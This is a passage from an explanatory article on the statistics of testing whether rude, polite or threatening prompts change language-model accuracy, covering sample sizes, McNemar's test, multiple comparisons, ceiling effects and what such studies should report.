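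The limits in the formula have to be the lowest and highest values a rating can actually take. Mehta and colleagues say all eight of their ratings run from 0 to 1, but their formulas for coherence, responsiveness and context retention can go down to −1. Each of those three ratings has twice the range of the other five, so it can change the composite score by twice as much.

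## How many prompts are needed to compare tones or models?

It takes about 480 different prompts to reliably detect a four-percentage-point drop in accuracy, and about 1,950 to detect a two-point drop. These estimates hold if changing the tone changes whether the answer is correct on one prompt in ten. Running each prompt many times does not replace adding new ones. The 50-question test behind the 2025 headlines was far too small to rank tones, regardless of the number of runs.

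### More trials or more prompts?

A score depends partly on which prompts the researcher happened to choose and partly on which answers the model happened to give. For *n* prompts with *k* trials each,

variance of the score = (variance between prompts) / *n* + (variance between trials) / (*nk*)

The standard error is the square root of the sum of two terms, one for the variance between prompts and one for the variance between trials. The variance between prompts is larger when some prompts are much harder than others, and the variance between trials is larger when the model often changes its answer to the same prompt. Adding prompts shrinks both terms, but adding trials per prompt shrinks only the second.

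Run-by-run scores from Kumar and Dobariya's July 2026 test show how much variance can come from differences between runs and from the choice of questions. With the rude prefix, GPT-4o averaged 89.04% accuracy on 570 questions over ten runs, with scores from 88.07% to 89.82%. That spread implies a standard error of about 0.6 points from differences between runs alone. The full standard error of a single run is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 570), or 1.3 points, so nearly four-fifths of the variance comes from the choice of questions. The table applies the same variances to tests of other sizes.

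| Prompts | Trials of each | Total answers | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 3.9 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.4 |

For the same 500 answers, 500 prompts give a standard error about a third as large as 50 prompts with ten trials each.

Other tests have also found limited benefit from repeating the same questions. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou and Wen, 2026) measured the variance between problems and between repeated trials for 16 models on 99 coding problems. Even unlimited trials would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% at most. Two or three runs are still useful, because a single run can't show how much of the variance comes from the trials. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways of spending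 a fixed number of calls on MMLU questions. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as prioritizing new questions.

Repeated trials are more valuable for comparisons. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on the same questions. In the difference between two models' scores, variation between trials usually outweighed variation between questions, because a hard question tends to be hard for both models and its difficulty cancels out. The same should be true of two tones given to one model, where

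variance of the loss = (variance between prompts' losses) / *n* + (variance between neutral trials + variance between hostile trials) / (*nk*)

In Wang's example using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if each answers every problem once and the results are not paired by problem. Pairing the results and averaging many answers per problem lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. The benefit of averaging depends on temperature. On another coding test, most of the variation came from differences between trials at a temperature of 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2.

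Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave the same results in every run of Dobariya and Kumar's May 2026 test.

### What ten runs of 50 questions can show

In the 2025 study, GPT-4o answered the same 50 questions ten times in each tone and scored four points higher with very rude prompts than with very polite ones. Dobariya and Kumar tested this difference using the ten run scores as their sample and reported a p-value of 0.0. But the spread between runs reflects only how consistently GPT-4o answered those 50 questions. With enough runs, the difference would have been significant even if tone had changed the answer to only one question.

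Treating the questions as the sample gives a very different result. The coin-toss calculation, formally called McNemar's exact test, uses only the questions whose outcome changed. A four-point gap on 50 questions is a net change of two questions. The table shows the p-values for several possible splits of the changed questions.

| Right only when very rude | Right only when very polite | Gap in points | p-value |
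|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 1 | 14 | 0.04 |

If the 4-point gap that made the news came from two questions that changed in the same direction, p = 0.5, which is no evidence of a general effect. At least six questions must change in one direction, and none in the other, for p to fall below 0.05. A 50-question test with one outcome per question therefore can't detect a gap smaller than 12 points.

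The published averages don't show how many questions changed. A four-point gap could also come from ten questions each becoming 20 points more likely to be answered correctly. Because all ten would have changed in the same direction, the p-value would be 0.002.

But the run scores make this unlikely. Every very polite run scored 80% or 82%, and the average was 80.8%, so six runs had 40 correct answers and four had 41. The very rude runs had between 41 and 43. If ten questions had each gone from a 40% chance of being right to a 60% chance, the highest and lowest of the ten scores in each tone would typically have differed by about five questions. Most questions therefore probably had nearly the same outcome every time, and the gap between the tones probably came from a handful. Question-by-question results would show whether this is right.

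The two tests measure different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in the first but not the second. The next table applies this distinction to tests of tone.

| What the analysis treats as a sample | What a significant result supports |
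|---|---|
| Runs | The same model would show a difference again on these questions with these prefixes |
| Questions | The same model would show a difference on similar questions with these prefixes |
| Questions and prefixes | The same model would show a difference on similar questions with similar insults |

None of these analyses supports a claim about other models. Their conclusions also depend on the model staying the same. The gap nearly vanished in the February 2026 rerun, so even the narrowest conclusion no longer held.

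GPT-4o's accuracy loss under threats in May 2026 needs the same caution. The run-level p-value in Dobariya and Kumar's paper is 0.00016, but the loss of 2.05 points is about 12 questions out of 570. If the threats changed 30 outcomes, 21 for the worse and 9 for the better, McNemar's test gives p = 0.04. If they changed 40, 26 for the worse and 14 for the better, p is 0.08. The loss is well established for those 570 questions but much less certain for other questions.

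### How large a test needs to be

Before they begin, researchers can calculate how many questions they need. To do this, they have to choose the smallest loss they want to detect and the power of the test, which is the probability of a significant result if the loss is real. A common choice for power is 80%.

Suppose the model answers each question once in each tone. A question counts as +1 if the answer is right only in the neutral condition, −1 if it is right only in the hostile one, and 0 if the outcome is the same. If a share *c* of the questions change outcome and the average loss is *D*, the variance of these values is *c* − *D*². The number of questions needed is approximately

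*n* = 7.85 × (*c* − *D*²) / *D*²

The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of 0.05 and 0.84 to a power of 80%. If 10% of questions change outcome, detecting a two-point loss requires 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.0004) / 0.0004, or about 1,950 questions. Detecting a four-point loss requires about 480.

| Share of questions that change | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 4 points |
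|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 970 | 240 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 1,950 | 480 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 970 |

Halving the loss quadruples the number of questions.

The 10% share is a plausible assumption. In Kumar and Dobariya's July test, 33 of 570 outcomes (6%) for Flash Lite differed between the neutral and rude prefixes. Wang's rule of thumb for two different models implies a share of about 16% when both score 80%. Outcomes should usually differ less often between two tones given to one model than between two models. A small pilot test would give a better estimate for a particular model and task.

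If 10% of outcomes change between conditions, a test of 198 questions can detect a loss of about 6 points with 80% power. The detectable loss falls to 3.7 points with 570 questions and to 2.3 with the 1,446 used by Cai and colleagues. On a 50-question test, only about five outcomes would change, and even five changes in the same direction are not statistically significant. A test this small would usually miss a real four-point effect. If the result did reach significance, the measured gap would be at least 12 points, which is three or more times the true effect.

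Repeating each prompt can reduce the number of questions needed, but it requires many more answers. Suppose half the variance in the two-point example comes from differences between repeated trials. Running each prompt ten times would then lower the requirement from 1,950 questions to about 1,075, but raise the total number of answers from 3,900 to 21,500. This makes sense when good questions are scarce, as in specialised legal or medical work, but not when the researcher has thousands of suitable questions.

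Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new test, based on an example in which detecting a three-point difference between two models takes 969. That figure should be 727, because the example's assumptions give a variance of 1/12 for the difference between the models, but the calculation uses 1/9. His recommendation is still reasonable, because variation between trials, which the example assumes is zero, would increase the number needed.

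The *n* in these formulas is the number of independent questions. The 250 prompts in the 2025 study are 50 questions, each written in five tones, so *n* is 50. Several questions about one passage provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. For DROP, a reading test, Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error. A tone study needs a similar adjustment if it translates each question into several languages or asks for several changes to one program.

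### Many comparisons

Cai and colleagues made 54 subject-level comparisons, covering three models, six subjects and three pairs of tones. Four were significant. If tone had no effect, 2.7 (54 × 0.05) would be significant on average. If the comparisons were also independent, four or more would be significant about 28% of the time.

They say they did not adjust for this because they had chosen a limited number of comparisons in advance. Choosing in advance prevents researchers from picking out striking results afterwards, but it doesn't reduce the number of false positives among 54 tests. None of the four results would remain statistically significant after a correction for all 54.

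The "You poor creature" prefix may have had an effect even if no single subject shows convincing evidence of one, because small losses in several subjects can add up to convincing evidence. Combining the two published domain results, weighted by number of questions, gives one comparison between neutral and very rude prompts for each model.

| Model | Loss on all 1,446 questions | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
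|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.2 | 0.2 to 2.1 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.1 | −1.0 to 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.6 | 0.6 to 2.6 | 0.002 |

With three comparisons, the corrected significance threshold is 0.017. Llama's loss is clearly significant at that threshold, and GPT-4o mini's narrowly misses it. Cai and colleagues conclude that tone effects become negligible when they combine subjects, but these figures suggest a small, real loss for Llama and probably for GPT-4o mini. Some of the loss may come from adding any sentence to the prompt, whatever its tone. Compared with the very polite prefix, Llama's loss was 1.1 points (0.2 to 2.1).

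Researchers should choose one main comparison that uses all the questions before they begin, and treat differences between subjects as ideas to test later. If they choose several main comparisons, they still need to correct for multiple comparisons. Each extra comparison makes the significance threshold stricter, so testing seven tones on ten models requires far more questions than testing one insult on one model.

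### Comparing the losses of two models

If insults lower model A's score significantly but not model B's, that doesn't show that A is more sensitive to rudeness. A's loss may be just above the threshold for significance and B's just below it.

In Cai and colleagues' results on science questions, for example, GPT-4o mini scored 1.39 points lower with very rude prompts than with very polite ones, and Gemini scored 1.16 points lower. Only GPT-4o mini's drop was statistically significant. But the difference between the two drops is only 0.23 points, with a confidence interval from about −1.6 to 2.1, so there is no evidence that either model is more sensitive to tone.

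The same mistake is possible when the losses look quite different. On law questions, Llama scored 1.93 points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones, a significant drop, while GPT-4o mini's score did not change. The interval for the difference between the two losses runs from about −0.4 to 4.2 points, so GPT-4o mini might be just as sensitive as Llama.

The correct comparison subtracts one loss from the other:

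difference in losses = (A neutral − A hostile) − (B neutral − B hostile)

If both models answered the same questions, the researcher should calculate this for each question, average the results and take the standard error from their spread. When only the published losses are available, and the chance errors in them are unrelated,

standard error of the difference = √(standard error of A's loss² + standard error of B's loss²)

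The intervals above and in this paragraph use this second method. Over all 1,446 questions, Llama lost 1.7 points more than Gemini (0.3 to 3.1), which is reasonable evidence that Llama was more sensitive to this insult. GPT-4o mini lost 1.2 points more than Gemini (−0.1 to 2.6), which is weaker evidence that it was more sensitive than Gemini.

Comparing two models' accuracy losses takes more questions than measuring one model's loss, because both measurements contain chance errors. If 10% of outcomes change for each model and the changes are unrelated, detecting a two-point difference between the losses takes about 3,900 questions, twice as many as detecting a two-point loss in one model. Showing that frontier models lose less accuracy under rude prompts than small models do requires this comparison.

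### Ceilings and perfect scores

Accuracy losses are harder to compare when models start from different scores. Suppose an insult reduces the odds of a correct answer (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) by 40% for three models. A model that starts at 50% accuracy falls to 37.5%, a loss of 12.5 points. One that starts at 90% loses 5.6 points, and one that starts at 99% loses only 0.7. Because of this ceiling effect, the strongest model looks almost immune even though its odds fell by the same proportion.

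Detecting a loss as small as 0.7 points with more questions of the same difficulty would take thousands of them. Harder questions are a better solution, but the researcher has to choose them carefully. Selecting questions by the model's neutral answers and then using those same answers as the baseline creates a false loss. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, whatever the tone. If the researcher keeps only the questions it got right in the neutral condition, the neutral score will be 100%. The hostile score will still be about 70%, so hostility will seem to lower accuracy by about 30 points. The researcher can avoid this by running the neutral prompts again after the selection and using the new answers as the baseline.

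A model can also answer every prompt in a small test and still have a substantial refusal rate. If the model refuses hostile prompts at a rate *f*, the chance of seeing no refusals in 20 independent prompts is (1 − *f*)²⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 14%, so after 20 prompts without a refusal, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the refusal rate is about 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 prompts without a refusal.

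The usual formula for a confidence interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when all 20 out of 20 answers are correct, because the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula also gives intervals that are too narrow in less extreme cases. In its simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

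For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which is an alternative formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with an initial assumption about which scores are plausible. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For two sets of answers to the same questions, they recommend a Bayesian method that keeps the answers paired by question. Miller recommends the usual formula for tests with many questions, where the methods give nearly the same result.

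### Insults are a sample too

Each study tests a sample of the many ways to be rude. Cai and colleagues used one very rude prefix, and the published examples in Dobariya and Kumar's 2025 paper include three, one of which calls the model a "gofer". A test with thousands of questions and one insult can measure that insult's effect precisely, but it can't show whether other insults have the same effect.

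Changes in wording unrelated to rudeness can shift accuracy by as much as the losses in these studies. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, accuracy on MMLU ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% as the prompt design varied. That 1.4-point range is about as large as the losses of GPT-4o mini and Llama over all 1,446 questions. A researcher who uses only one neutral and one rude prompt can't tell whether such a loss comes from the rudeness or from some other feature of the wording.

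A comparison of tones needs several neutral prefixes and several insults. Suppose the effects of prefixes with the same tone have a standard deviation of 1 point. With one neutral prefix and one insult, the choice of wording adds a standard error of √(1 + 1), or about 1.4 points, however many questions the test has. With ten of each, it adds √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 0.45 points.

Testing several insults instead of one need not require more answers. A researcher with 570 questions could divide them at random among ten insults, so that each insult appears with 57 questions, and do the same with ten neutral prefixes. The results for each insult would be imprecise, but the average across all ten would represent rudeness much better than any single insult could.

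The researcher can then check whether the insults all move the score in the same direction, using the same coin-toss calculation for phrases as for questions. If three insults all lower the score, p = 0.25, since three fair coins all land the same way a quarter of the time. If six all lower it, p = 0.03. This check ignores the size of each loss, but it shows why three phrases are too few to support a claim about rudeness in general.

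A researcher who invents the insults may prefer theatrical ones, such as "You poor creature", that few users would write. Taking them from chat records instead, and removing any that change the task, would make the results more relevant to real users. As with the main comparison, the researcher should choose the insults before seeing how the model responds to them.

### What a study should report

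A study of tone should report the following, so that readers can judge its results and repeat its calculations:

- the exact model version, the test dates, the settings and the full text of every prompt
- separate counts of questions, phrases per tone and trials per prompt
- the main comparison chosen in advance, and the number of other comparisons made
- for each pair of tones, how many questions had better, worse or unchanged results
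- the loss in percentage points, with a confidence interval that treats questions as the sample
- the neutral score of each model, so that ceiling effects are visible
- refusals and unreadable answers in each tone
- for any claim that one model is more sensitive than another, the difference between their losses and its confidence interval
- a downloadable file with the result of every trial
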